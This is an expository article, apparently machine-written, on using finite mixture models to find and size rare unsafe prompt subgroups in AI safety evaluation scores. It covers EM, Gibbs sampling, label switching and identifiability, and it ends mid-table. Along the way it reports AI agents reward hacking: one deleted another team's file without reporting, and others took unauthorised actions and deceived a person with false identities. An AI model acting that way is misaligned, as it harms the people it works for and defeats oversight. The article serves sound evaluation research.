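# Finite mixture models for finding a rare unsafe subgroup in AI evaluation scores, and what limits estimates of its size

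## What an average safety score hides

A finite mixture model describes data that come from several groups when it isn't recorded which item came from which group. It represents the data as a weighted sum of a few distributions, one for each group, and analysts use it to estimate how large the groups are and how their members differ. *An Overview of Mixture Models* (Young, 2008) mentions applications as different as young children's strategies on a cognitive task and market segments in banking.

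In AI safety evaluations, the items are prompts. A model may respond safely to nearly every prompt but fail often on a small set of them. Evaluators usually publish a single average score, which can be the same for a model that fails occasionally on every prompt. Mixture models are one tool for finding such a small set and estimating its size.

### From a prompt to a published average

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company Gray Swan's safety tests on new AI models, contains a typical average of this kind. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps) cheat on ordinary work. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% in a report dated November 18, 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% in a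 report dated November 17.

This cheating is called reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term for unintended solutions that bring a model a high reward in training, and evaluators now also use it for tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the tracker's examples, in which an agent had to free space in a shared build cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

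Evaluators compute a figure like 8.0% from a set of N prompts. For an agent, each prompt is a whole scenario with instructions, files and tools. The evaluators run the model m times on each prompt, because a language model picks its words partly at random and may respond harmlessly the first time and harmfully the second. A judge scores each response 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is not, so a higher score means less safe. Each prompt's score is the mean of its m response scores, and the published figure is the mean of the N prompt scores.

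The judge can be a person, a program or another language model. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for cheating on programming problems, used three automatic methods: extra tests the agent never saw, a language model that assessed the agent's conduct, and a check for edits to the test files. It compared all three with human review.

The risk of prompt i, written rᵢ, is the probability that a model's response to that prompt is unsafe. Evaluators can only estimate this probability. The published average estimates the mean risk across all N prompts, (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N)/N, but doesn't show the risk of each prompt.

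A small change in wording can greatly change prompt risk. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play chess with a chess engine within reach, and told it that the test measured "your ability". Astra used the engine in 20 of 20 runs. When Hoang added a file defining "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the engine in 0 of 5 runs. If using the engine counts as cheating, these results estimate two prompt risks, the second only roughly. A true risk of 45% would still produce no cheating in 5 runs about one time in twenty. Under the original wording, a true risk of 86% would produce cheating in all 20 runs about as rarely.

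### Four ways to reach 8%

Different patterns of cheating can produce the same mean of 8% across the 25 scenarios. The agent might always cheat on two scenarios and never on the other 23, or it might cheat 8% of the time on every scenario. Many cases between these two also give a mean of 8%. In the table, w is the share of scenarios in the failing group, p₁ is the failure probability inside that group, and p₀ is the failure probability in the other scenarios.

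| Failing group | p₁ | p₀ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 25 scenarios (w = 0.08) | 100% | 0% | 8% |
| 4 of 25 scenarios (w = 0.16) | 50% | 0% | 8% |
| 5 of 25 scenarios (w = 0.20) | 32% | 2% | 8% |
| No separate group | – | 8% | 8% |

The average equals (1 − w)p₀ + wp₁. This is one equation with three unknowns, so measuring the average more precisely can't determine w, p₀ and p₁. This is also true of very good results. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could come from an agent that cheated in one run out of five on a single scenario and never cheated on the other 24.

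If every scenario carries an 8% risk of failure, a user who runs any one of them ten times has a 57% chance of seeing at least one failure. If two scenarios always fail and the rest never do, most users will never see a failure, and the few who run either of those two will see one every time. Developers can study two scenarios that always fail and perhaps fix them one by one, but a small risk spread over every scenario calls for a change in the model's general behaviour.

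An error margin does not resolve the ambiguity. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% around the 4.1% result of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but this interval concerns only the average. The correct width of such an interval can even depend on how the failures are spread across scenarios, which is unknown. Suppose evaluators draw 25 scenarios at random from a large stock, run each five times and find a mean failure rate of 8%. If 8% of the stock always fails and the rest never does, the standard error of the mean (the typical distance between the sample's mean and the stock's) is about 5.4 percentage points. If every scenario in the stock fails 8% of the time, the standard error is about 2.4 points.

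Results for each scenario would narrow the possibilities considerably, but neither the tracker's summary page nor Faisal's account of it contains any. Gray Swan keeps its test items private. According to Faisal, it publishes data per model and per environment, with the 25 scenarios spread over 11 environments, or a little over two per environment on average. Environment-level data could reveal two scenarios that always fail, because their environments would have much higher failure rates than the rest. It could not settle milder cases. For example, a 50% failure rate in an environment with two scenarios could mean that one always fails and the other never does, or that each fails half the time.

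METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, released much finer data in a collection called MALT. Its public part contains 7,179 labelled transcripts of agents working on 169 software and research tasks, so anyone can compute a failure rate for each task. Estimating prompt risk, however, requires repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt, and MALT has few of these. Its roughly 42 runs per task come from 18 models, so each model has only two or three runs per task on average. METR also looked for cheating and deliberate underperformance when it assembled the collection, and it prompted some of the behaviour, so the share of bad runs in MALT does not indicate their share in ordinary use.

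### The mixture formula

A mixture model puts the idea of a failing group into a formula for the distribution of scores:

f(x) = (1 − w) f₀(x) + w f₁(x)

Here x is a prompt's score and f(x) is its density, the relative frequency of that score among all prompts. The background component, f₀, is the distribution of scores among ordinary prompts, where the model is mostly safe, and f₁ is the distribution of scores in the failing group. The mixing weight, w, is the share of prompts in the failing group. If w = 0.02, about 980 of 1,000 prompts have scores that follow f₀ and about 20 have scores that follow f₁. The analyst sees one histogram of all 1,000 scores, with no labels showing which group each prompt belongs to.

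The distribution used for each component depends on the kind of score. If a judge marks each of m independent responses to a prompt as safe or unsafe, and all prompts in a group have the same risk, the number of unsafe responses per prompt follows a binomial distribution. The probability that a response is unsafe is p₀ in the background group and p₁ in the failing group. For a severity rating on a continuous scale, analysts often use a normal distribution for each group.

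Nothing limits the model to two groups. With K of them the formula becomes

f(x) = w₀f₀(x) + w₁f₁(x) + … (K terms in all)

where each weight is greater than zero and the weights add up to 1. The two-group formula is the case K = 2, with w₀ = 1 − w and w₁ = w. As Young sets out, if q numbers describe each component, the whole model has Kq + K − 1 unknowns, since the last weight follows from the others. Two binomial groups have three unknowns (w, p₀ and p₁), and two normal curves have five.

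In 1894, the English statistician Karl Pearson fitted a model of this form to body measurements of crabs from Naples. The measurements had a lopsided distribution, which he reproduced as the sum of two normal curves. Young counts him among the first to use mixture models and to notice two problems that researchers still work on: how to estimate the unknowns, and whether the data determine them at all.

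### Existence, size and membership

People looking for an unsafe subgroup may want to know whether one exists, how large it is, or which prompts belong to it. Evidence that is enough to answer one of these questions may be useless for the others.

Failures alone do not establish that a failing group exists. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Each model therefore has a prompt risk above zero on at least one task, but the failures may not be concentrated on a few tasks. For example, 25 scenarios with a risk of 8% each would produce failures without any failing group.

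The size of the group, w, is a share of a particular population of prompts. Gray Swan's researchers wrote their own 25 scenarios. Even if exactly two of them always fail, making w 8% for those scenarios, w could be far smaller or larger for the tasks that customers give their agents.

A fitted mixture model assigns each prompt a probability of belonging to the failing group. An analyst can know the group's size well and still be unable to identify its members. If the scores of the two groups overlap heavily, a large sample may show that about 2% of prompts are in the failing group, even though hardly any single prompt clearly belongs there. Conversely, a tester who finds five prompts that reliably produce unsafe responses has identified some members but may not know how many others there are.

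### What "unsafe subgroup" can mean

In the formula above, the subgroup is a set of prompts on which the model's risk is high, such as requests on one topic or in one language. Writers on AI safety use similar language for two other things.

An average safety score can hide a mode of behaviour that appears on some runs of any prompt. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute published a test in which agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions online, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. According to *Los agentes de OpenAI y Anthropic ya mintieron en una prueba* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, the evaluators repeated one cybersecurity exercise 122 times and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. One agent invented false identities on the internet to deceive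 a person.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, almost the same as Gemini 4 Neon's average over 25 scenarios. But every run here used the same exercise, so the subgroup consists of runs, and a search for dangerous prompts would find nothing to separate. A model that slipped into an unsafe mode on 8% of its runs, whatever the task, would have an 8% risk on each of the 25 scenarios in Gray Swan's benchmark. Even the 8.2% may combine different rates for two models, since Anthropic's model accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's for two.

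The unsafe subgroup can also mean the responses that are truly unsafe, whatever the judge decided. Efroni's *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) points out that human inspectors and language-model judges can both be unreliable at detecting reward hacking. The benchmark avoids this problem by deliberately building loopholes into the tasks, so that a program can register when an agent uses one. Without such loopholes, different judges pick out different groups. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes checking the same runs with a language-model monitor and with a rule that singled out high-scoring runs. Both methods caught the same two cases of cheating, but the monitor found two more that the rule missed, and the rule found one that the monitor missed. METR concluded that its count might be a significant underestimate.

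Long transcripts make the judge's work even harder. Meta's HackBench consists of 169 agent runs in which human auditors marked the cheating, typically a single command among a few hundred. 杨 (2026) reported in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* that the best model scored 64.88 out of 100 at locating those commands, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

Sometimes people disagree about what counts as unsafe even before a judge reads any transcripts. METR found many runs of one programming task in which the agent wrongly assumed that it had the answers to the problems. METR was unsure whether to call the result reward hacking. Hoang's chess experiment is similarly ambiguous. A model trained to use tools could reasonably take "your ability" to include the tools available to it, and in that case none of the 20 runs with the engine involved cheating.

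## The hidden group label and how mixtures are fitted

A mixture model gives each prompt i an unobserved label Zᵢ, called an allocation variable, which equals 1 if the prompt belongs to the failing group and 0 if it belongs to the background. If analysts knew the labels, they could find w by counting the ones and describe each group from its own scores. Fitting methods do roughly the same, using probabilities in place of the missing labels.

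### From the label to the score and back

As Green (2017) explains in *Introduction to finite mixtures*, a mixture is equivalent to a draw in two steps. First comes the label, which is 1 with probability w. Then comes the score, from f₁ if the label is 1 and from f₀ if it is 0. A prompt can reach a given score x by either route, so the density of x is the sum over both:

f(x) = P(Z = 0) f₀(x) + P(Z = 1) f₁(x) = (1 − w) f₀(x) + w f₁(x)

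This is the mixture formula again, so the label adds no new assumption about the scores. It is also not evidence that the groups are real. Green warns that analysts may be tempted to interpret the labels even when they chose a mixture only as a convenient way to describe an odd-shaped histogram.

Bayes' rule goes from the score back to the label. The membership probability of a prompt with score x, written t(x), is the probability that its label is 1:

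t(x) = w f₁(x) / [(1 − w) f₀(x) + w f₁(x)]

Suppose that 1% of prompts belong to the failing group. Ordinary prompts have severity scores that follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and failing prompts have scores that follow N(2, 1). A score of 2 is typical of failing prompts and 7.4 times as likely for them as for ordinary prompts. But ordinary prompts are 99 times as common, so the odds that a prompt scoring 2 is a failing one are 7.4 to 99, a probability of about 7%. In a set of 10,000 prompts, about 115 would score between 1.9 and 2.1, and only about eight of those would be failing prompts.

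The membership probability rises to 36% at a score of 3 and passes 50% at about 3.3. Only about 10% of the failing group score that high. An analyst who listed every prompt above 3.3 would get about 15 of the 10,000 prompts, ten failing and five ordinary. The list would miss the other 90 failing prompts.

### Estimating the size without naming the members

Counting the names on that list would put the group at 0.15% of all prompts, when its true share is 1%. Adding up the membership probabilities gives the right answer. Their average over the whole population is

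∫ t(x) f(x) dx = ∫ w f₁(x) dx = w

because f(x) cancels the denominator of t(x), and the area under f₁, as under any density, is 1.

In the example, the membership probability averages only 16% for failing prompts and 0.8% for ordinary ones. Over 10,000 prompts, the probabilities add up to about 100, the true number of failing prompts. About 84 of that total comes from the small probabilities of ordinary prompts, which make up for the low probabilities of the failing ones.

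Efron's *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008) analyzes a study that compared the activity of 6,033 genes in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 healthy men. Under the fitted model, 7% of the genes, about 422, belonged to the group whose activity differed between the two sets of men, but only 51 genes had at least an 80% probability of belonging to it. Efron expected a repeat of the study to produce a different list of about 50 genes, with hardly any overlap.

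The averaging argument requires the right f₀ and f₁. For the genes, Efron could take the background from theory, since the test statistic of a gene with no real difference should follow N(0, 1). But the theoretical background clearly did not fit another of his examples, a comparison of test results in 3,748 Californian high schools. Safety scores have no theoretical background distribution, and a small error in the assumed one can lead an analyst to estimate the size of a group that does not exist. Suppose that there is no failing group and that ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 1.1. An analyst who assumes a standard deviation of 1, and a failing group at N(2, 1), will estimate w at about 2%, however many prompts the sample contains. The membership probabilities will also average about 2%, but this agreement does not test the model, because in a maximum-likelihood fit they always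 average to the fitted w.

### The expectation-maximization algorithm

In practice analysts know neither w nor the two distributions, and most of them estimate all the unknowns by maximum likelihood. The likelihood is the probability density of the observed scores, seen as a function of the unknowns. Its logarithm is a sum over prompts:

log-likelihood = Σ ln[(1 − w) f₀(xᵢ) + w f₁(xᵢ)]

The maximum-likelihood estimates are the values that maximize this sum. No simple formula gives them, because each logarithm contains a sum. The usual method is the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin named in 1977. For two normal groups, it works as follows.

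1. Choose starting values for w, for the group means μ₀ and μ₁, and for the group variances.
2. In the E-step, compute each prompt's membership probability tᵢ from the current values, using Bayes' rule.
3. In the M-step, update the unknowns as if each prompt belonged to the failing group to the extent tᵢ and to the background to the extent 1 − tᵢ:
   - new w = Σtᵢ / N
   - new μ₁ = Σtᵢxᵢ / Σtᵢ
   - new μ₀ = Σ(1 − tᵢ)xᵢ / Σ(1 − tᵢ)
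   - new variance of the failing group = Σtᵢ(xᵢ − μ₁)² / Σtᵢ, and likewise for the background with 1 − tᵢ
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the log-likelihood hardly changes.

The same scheme works for safe/unsafe judgements if the E-step uses binomial probabilities instead of normal densities. The updates for p₁ and p₀ are the same two formulas given for the means.

Take six scores: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 3. Fix both variances at 1 and start from w = 0.20, μ₀ = 0 and μ₁ = 2. The E-step gives these membership probabilities:

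| Score | tᵢ |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.005 |
| −0.5 | 0.012 |
| 0 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.084 |
| 1 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.932 |

The tᵢ add up to 1.266, so the new w is 1.266/6 = 0.211. The sum of tᵢxᵢ is 3.027, so the new μ₁ is 3.027/1.266 = 2.39. The background mean barely changes, to −0.01. The log-likelihood rises from −9.56 to −9.42. A second round gives w = 0.194 and μ₁ = 2.59, as the failing component shifts toward the single score of 3.

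EM never lowers the log-likelihood from one round to the next, but progress can be very slow when the group is small. In *Convergence of the EM Algorithm for Gaussian Mixtures with Unbalanced Mixing Coefficients*, Naim and Gildea (2012) simulated two normal groups whose means were four standard deviations apart, with 2.5% of the data in the smaller one. After 100 rounds, EM estimated the small group's share as 5.9% and its mean as −0.5, while the true values were 2.5% and −5. When the groups were equal in size and the same distance apart, EM reached nearly accurate estimates in 12 rounds. With the distance doubled, EM found the 2.5% group in 23 rounds.

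The slow run was still moving toward the right answer, and EM usually reached it if it ran for much longer. With a small weight and some overlap, the log-likelihood has a long, flat ridge, so each round gains very little. A common stopping rule, which Young also uses, ends the run once the gain from one round falls below a threshold. This can happen far from the maximum, and in the simulation, stopping there would have more than doubled the apparent size of the group. A much stricter threshold helps. Naim and Gildea also proposed a faster variant, which raises the two terms in the membership formula to a power. The power first increases above 1, to make the memberships more clear-cut, and then returns to 1.

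### Gibbs sampling

EM returns a single value for each unknown, while a Bayesian analysis returns a distribution for each, called the posterior. The posterior combines the data with a prior distribution that the analyst chose beforehand. The posterior of w directly shows which group sizes remain plausible.

An exact calculation would have to cover all 2ᴺ possible sets of labels for N prompts in two groups. Celeux, Kamary and colleagues (2018), in *Computational Solutions for Bayesian Inference in Mixture Models*, recall that around 1990 an optimised program needed a week to process a sample of 30, which has about a billion possible sets of labels. Gibbs sampling avoids covering them all by drawing sets of labels at random, with more probable sets drawn more often. Each sweep has three steps.

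1. For each prompt, compute tᵢ as in EM, then draw a label that is 1 with probability tᵢ.
2. Count the ones, n₁, and draw a new w from a beta distribution with parameters a + n₁ and b + N − n₁. The numbers a and b express the prior.
3. Draw new means for both groups, given the labels. If both groups have a known variance σ² and the prior for each mean is N(0, 10σ²), the new μ₁ comes from a normal distribution. Its mean is the sum of the scores labelled 1 divided by n₁ + 0.1, and its variance is σ²/(n₁ + 0.1).

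After thousands of sweeps, the analyst discards the early ones and treats the remaining values of w as a sample from the posterior. The share of sweeps in which a prompt had the label 1 estimates its membership probability, accounting for uncertainty in w and the means. *A fast non-reversible sampler for Bayesian mixture models* (2025) still builds on allocation variables and calls their use a popular strategy.

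The prior matters more for a rare group than for a common one. Setting a = b = 1 makes every value of w equally likely beforehand. If a sweep then labels 2 of 200 prompts (1%) as failing, it draws w from a distribution with a mean of 1.5%. Celeux and colleagues report that the prior still affects mixture estimates at sample sizes that would seem large enough in most settings. Some sweeps may put no prompts in the failing group, in which case step 3 draws μ₁ from the prior alone.

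### Label switching

The mixture formula does not determine which group is number 0 and which is number 1. Swapping the two groups, so that w becomes 1 − w, leaves f(x) unchanged. With K groups there are K! equivalent numberings. This does little harm in maximum likelihood, where the analyst can see from the one fitted solution which group has the higher scores. It is a major problem for Bayesian sampling, as *Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units* (2015) points out, because the numbering can change during a run. If the true w is 2% and the labels are swapped for half of the run, the average of w over the whole run is 50%.

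When the groups are distinct, an ordinary Gibbs sampler seldom switches between equivalent solutions, because nearly all the labels would have to change together. Celeux and colleagues describe a version that randomly shuffles the labels after every sweep. This version visits all the equivalent solutions equally often, and the analyst separates them afterwards.

Green recommends estimating only quantities that do not depend on how the components are numbered. One is the weight of the component with the higher mean, which matches the intended meaning of "failing group". But this rule can pick the wrong component in sweeps where the rare component is empty. The empty component's mean then comes from the prior, and if ordinary scores centre on 0, it falls below the ordinary mean about half the time. When that happens, the rule labels the ordinary group as failing and gives a w close to 100%.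 Calling the smaller component the failing group avoids this error but assumes that failures are in the minority. Young warns that ordering by weight also biases the estimates when both weights are close to 50%.

### Components that collapse onto a few scores

If each normal component has its own variance, the likelihood has no maximum. Chen (2016) gives a short proof in *Consistency of the MLE under mixture models*. When one component is centred exactly on a single score and its standard deviation shrinks towards zero, its density at that score grows without limit. The other component covers the remaining scores, so their contributions to the log-likelihood stay finite. Each tenfold reduction in the standard deviation adds about 2.3 to the log-likelihood. More data don't help, because the likelihood is unbounded for a sample of any size.

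A collapsed component looks like a rare group because it has a tiny weight and a membership probability close to 1 for the prompt it is centered on. Rocci, Gattone and Di Mari (2016), in *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling*, cite a proof that EM converges to such a solution extremely fast once it gets near one.

A component can also settle on a few neighbouring scores, where the likelihood is high but finite. *Maximum likelihood estimation in constrained parameter spaces for mixtures of factor analyzers* (2013) credits N. E. Day with noting in 1969 that any small set of points close enough together can produce one of these spurious solutions. Such sets are common. Among 1,000 scores from a single N(0, 1) distribution, about 280 pairs lie within 0.001 of each other by chance, and about five of those lie above 1.5. If a component with a weight of 0.2%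 and a standard deviation of 0.0005 were centred on such a pair near a score of 2, both prompts would have a membership probability of about 95% and would look like a distinct, high-scoring group.

Fitting normal curves to averaged safe/unsafe judgements makes the problem worse. With five responses per prompt, the only possible scores are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so many prompts have exactly the same score. A normal component's variance can then shrink towards zero around all the prompts that scored 0.4. Binomial components for the counts of unsafe responses prevent this because no binomial probability exceeds 1, so the likelihood has an upper limit.

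### Local maxima and starting values

When the groups' means and variances are unknown, EM can climb from its starting point to a local maximum, a peak that is higher than its surroundings but lower than the best one. If f₀ and f₁ are known and only w is unknown, the log-likelihood is a concave function of w with a single peak, and EM is certain to reach it. *The EM Algorithm is Adaptively-Optimal for Unbalanced Symmetric Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes this for normal groups with known means.

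With three or more groups, even unlimited data do not remove false peaks in the likelihood. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, studied an easy case in which the groups have equal weights, known equal variances and well-separated means. If two of three groups lie fairly close together and the third lies far away, a fit can place one component between the two neighbours and the other two on the distant group. No small adjustment improves this fit, although it can be arbitrarily worse than the true solution. Jin and colleagues also proved that as the number of groups grows, the probability that EM ends in a bad solution from randomly chosen starting points approaches 1. For two equal groups, they found no false peaks in the example they plotted.

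Gibbs samplers can get stuck too. Celeux and colleagues show this with data from two groups that have weights of 70% and 30% and means of 0 and 2.5. The sampler started near a lower peak, where the two means were swapped, and stayed there.

The standard remedy is to run EM from many starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood, as the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) recommends. This works only if at least one start leads to the best peak, which is doubtful for a rare group. A common method picks two prompts at random and uses their scores as the starting means. If the failing group makes up 1% of prompts, 98% of starts will include no failing prompt, and an analyst would need about 150 starts for a 95% chance of including at least one. EM can sometimes reach the group from a start without one, but it is better to place some starting means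 among the highest scores. The textbook also suggests starting from the result of K-means, a simple clustering method. K-means minimises squared distances to the group centres, so it often splits a large group before it isolates a tiny one nearby.

### Remedies for collapse and what they assume

Fitting from many starting points makes collapse more likely if the variances are free. The run that collapsed furthest then has the highest likelihood, so choosing the run with the highest likelihood selects the worst solution. *Consistency for constrained maximum likelihood estimation and clustering* (2023) states that the maximum-likelihood problem has no solution without either constraints or a penalty.

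The simplest constraint is to give all groups the same variance. Chen proves that, if the number of groups is known, the maximum likelihood estimates then converge to the true values as the sample grows. Equal variance means that scores vary as much among failing prompts as among ordinary ones, which can easily be false. For example, if a model fails every time on a few prompts, those prompts all score exactly 1 and their variance is zero.

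In 1985, Richard Hathaway proposed a looser constraint that sets a lower bound c on the ratio between any two groups' standard deviations. With c = 0.2, for example, no group's standard deviation can be less than a fifth of another's. Rocci and colleagues explain that c is hard to choose because a value near 1 may exclude the correct solution, while a value near 0 allows the spurious ones again. They know of no accepted rule for samples of ordinary size. For a group that always fails, any bound above zero is wrong, and the analyst would do better to model the counts.

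Cappozzo, Greselin and Murphy (2019), in *Anomaly and Novelty detection for robust semi-supervised learning*, take the bound from data with known labels. One version of their method first estimates the known groups from labelled examples and holds those estimates fixed. It then searches new data for hidden groups, allowing variances to differ by no more than they do within and among the known groups. This limit is meant to keep the method from mistaking random patterns for new groups. An evaluator could use prompts that reviewers had confirmed as ordinary as the labelled examples. But with only one known group and one score per prompt, the rule requires all groups to have the same variance.

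A penalty discourages narrow components without forbidding them. Chen subtracts from the log-likelihood a term that becomes infinite as a component's standard deviation approaches zero, and proves that the resulting estimates converge to the true values. The penalty is equivalent to a Bayesian prior on the variance under which extremely narrow components are implausible. Its influence fades in large samples, but in a small sample where only a handful of prompts support the failing component, it can largely determine that component's width and so affect its estimated size.

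Analysts can also inspect the solutions and discard any that look spurious. The usual warning signs are a very small weight and a very small variance. Someone looking for a rare group can't treat a small weight as a warning sign, because a correct solution would have one too.

A method by Byungtae Seo and Daeyoung Kim, described by Rocci and colleagues, does not rely on the weight. For each candidate solution, it removes the k scores that contribute most to the likelihood and compares the solutions on the remaining data. A component that rests on two neighbouring scores loses its advantage once those two are removed, while a component with 50 members keeps most of it. The method assumes that a real group has clearly more than k members in the sample, but a failing group of 1% in a benchmark of 500 prompts has only about five.

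## When the data determine a group's size

If two mixtures with different values of w produce exactly the same distribution of scores, even an unlimited sample can't determine the size of the failing group. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. Whether w is identifiable depends mostly on what the analyst assumes about the shapes of the two components.

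### Identifiability and linear independence

The definition starts from a family of distributions that the analyst allows as components, for example all normal distributions. Suppose that two finite mixtures from this family have the same density:

a₁f₁ + … + a_K f_K = b₁g₁ + … + b_L g_L

Here the a's and b's are the mixing weights, and no component appears twice on the same side. Finite mixtures of the family are identifiable if this equation can hold only when both sides have the same components with the same weights. The order of the components doesn't matter, as in Young's definition of identifiability.

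*On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (2026) restates a necessary and sufficient condition that Sidney Yakowitz and John Spragins found in 1968: the distributions in the family must be linearly independent. This means that a combination c₁f₁ + … + cₙfₙ of different members equals zero at every score only if all the coefficients are zero.

If a linear combination of the densities with nonzero coefficients equals zero everywhere, its coefficients add up to 0, because each density has area 1. The positive coefficients therefore have the same total as the negative ones in absolute value. Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing both sides by that total gives two different mixtures with the same density. Conversely, if two different mixtures have the same density, subtracting one from the other gives a combination that equals zero everywhere.

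*A Cramér-Wold theorem for mixtures* (Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford, 2024) gives a family of three distributions that fails the test. The first always produces 0, the second always produces 1, and the third produces 1 with probability 2/3, so the third is a mixture of one third of the first and two thirds of the second. In a safety evaluation with one response per prompt, these would be prompts that never fail, always fail, or fail two times in three. If 6% of all responses are unsafe, 6% of the prompts may always fail, or 9% may fail two times in three, with the rest never failing. Both mixtures give 94% zeros and 6% ones, so adding more prompts cannot distinguish them.

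Tallis and Chesson (1982) prove in *Identifiability of Mixtures* that if a score has n possible values, an identifiable family can contain at most n component distributions. On a five-level severity scale, any six distributions are linearly dependent, so if an analyst allows six component shapes, at least one mixture has two different decompositions into those shapes. Fixing the number of groups can restore identifiability, as it does for counts of unsafe responses when each prompt gets enough responses.

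### Finite mixtures of normal distributions

Teicher (1961), in *Identifiability of Mixtures*, proved that mixtures are identifiable for a class of one-parameter families. In these families, the sum of two independent draws has a distribution in the same family, and its parameter is the sum of the original two. Poisson distributions, a common model for counts of rare events, have this property. Normal distributions with unknown means and variances have two parameters, so they need a different proof. Teicher (1963), in *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures*, proved that all finite mixtures of normal distributions are identifiable, although normal mixtures in general are not.

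*Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* (2026) points out that the criterion of Yakowitz and Spragins concerns only finite combinations. A normal distribution can be a combination of infinitely many other normal distributions without violating the criterion. Suppose, for example, that each prompt's severity score is normal with variance 1 around its own mean, and that these means follow N(0, 1). The scores of all prompts together then follow N(0, 2), exactly as they would if all prompts belonged to one group with variance 2.

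In a finite mixture, different normal densities are linearly independent, which we can prove from their upper tails. Suppose that c₁f₁ + … + cₙfₙ equals zero everywhere, where the f's are different normal densities. We choose the density with the largest variance or, if several tie, the one among them with the largest mean, and divide the equation by it. As the score x grows, every other ratio shrinks to zero because the chosen density has the heaviest upper tail, so its coefficient must be zero. Removing that density and repeating the argument shows that all the other coefficients are zero too.

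### If the shapes are unknown

This result applies only to scores that are normally distributed within each group. If the analyst allows any shape for both components, every w between 0 and 1 fits any continuous distribution of scores. For any such w, the failing group can be the highest-scoring share w of the prompts, and the background can be the rest. Each component is then a slice of f, rescaled to have area 1, and the two slices add up to f.

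Suppose that all scores come from a single N(0, 1) distribution. We could define a "failing group" as the 2% of scores above 2.05 or as the 30% above 0.52. In either case, the group and the remaining scores form a two-component mixture that reproduces the normal curve exactly. An analyst who prefers a mixture of two normals to these truncated components is assuming something about the components' shapes that the scores alone can't justify.

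Some weaker assumptions are enough to determine a group's size. *Inference for mixtures of symmetric distributions* (2007) requires only that all components have the same symmetric shape, shifted to different positions. With two groups, the mixture is then identifiable unless it is itself symmetric, which happens only when the groups are equal in size. This exception does not apply to a rare group. But the assumption means that the scores of failing prompts have exactly the same distribution as those of ordinary prompts, except for a higher centre. That would be wrong if, for example, nearly all ordinary prompts received the lowest score and failing prompts received scores across the whole scale.

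### A known background and an unknown failing group

Evaluators can usually estimate f₀ from a trusted set of prompts that reviewers have confirmed as ordinary. They have no comparable set for f₁ because they are still looking for the failing group.

Knowing f₀ doesn't make w identifiable in general, as Shen, Levine and Shang (2018) note in *An MM algorithm for estimation of a two component semiparametric density mixture*. The weight is all that is missing, however. Once an analyst knows w, subtraction gives the failing distribution:

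f₁(x) = [f(x) − (1 − w) f₀(x)] / w

For this reason, *Identifiability of two-component skew normal mixtures with one known component* (2018) can show that the weight is identifiable if and only if the whole mixture is.

Patra and Sen (2012), in *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing*, worked out which weights are possible. Let w be the true share and v a candidate. With v in place of w, the subtraction formula always gives a function with area 1, so v is possible if this function is never negative. Since f = (1 − w)f₀ + wf₁, the numerator becomes

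f − (1 − v) f₀ = w f₁ + (v − w) f₀

If v is at least w, neither term can be negative, so every larger share is possible. The extra members of the enlarged failing group are simply ordinary prompts. If v is smaller than w, the second term is negative, and the sum stays at or above zero only if v ≥ w(1 − f₁(x)/f₀(x)) at every score x. The smallest compatible share is therefore

w₀ = w (1 − ess inf f₁/f₀)

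where "ess inf", the essential infimum, is the lowest value of the ratio, ignoring any set of scores that has probability zero. (The formula for K groups used the symbol w₀ for the weight of the background. Here it means the smallest compatible share.) An analyst who doesn't know w or f₁ can find w₀ from 1 − w₀ = ess inf f/f₀, which involves only the distribution of all scores and the background.

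The identified set, the set of w values compatible with the data and the assumptions, is the whole interval from w₀ to 1. If the lowest value of f₁/f₀ is r, the failing distribution is a mixture of the background distribution, with weight r, and another distribution, with weight 1 − r. A share r of the failing group can then be attributed to the background, so even unlimited data reveal only the remaining share, 1 − r.

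### The calculation on a five-level score

Suppose that a judge rates each response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful), and that 3% of prompts belong to the failing group.

| Level | Ordinary prompts (f₀) | Failing prompts (f₁) | f₁/f₀ | All prompts (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 0.33 | 88.2% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 2.0 | 5.15% |
| 3 | 3% | 10% | 3.3 | 3.21% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 20% | 13.3 | 2.055% |
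| 5 | 0.5% | 30% | 60 | 1.385% |

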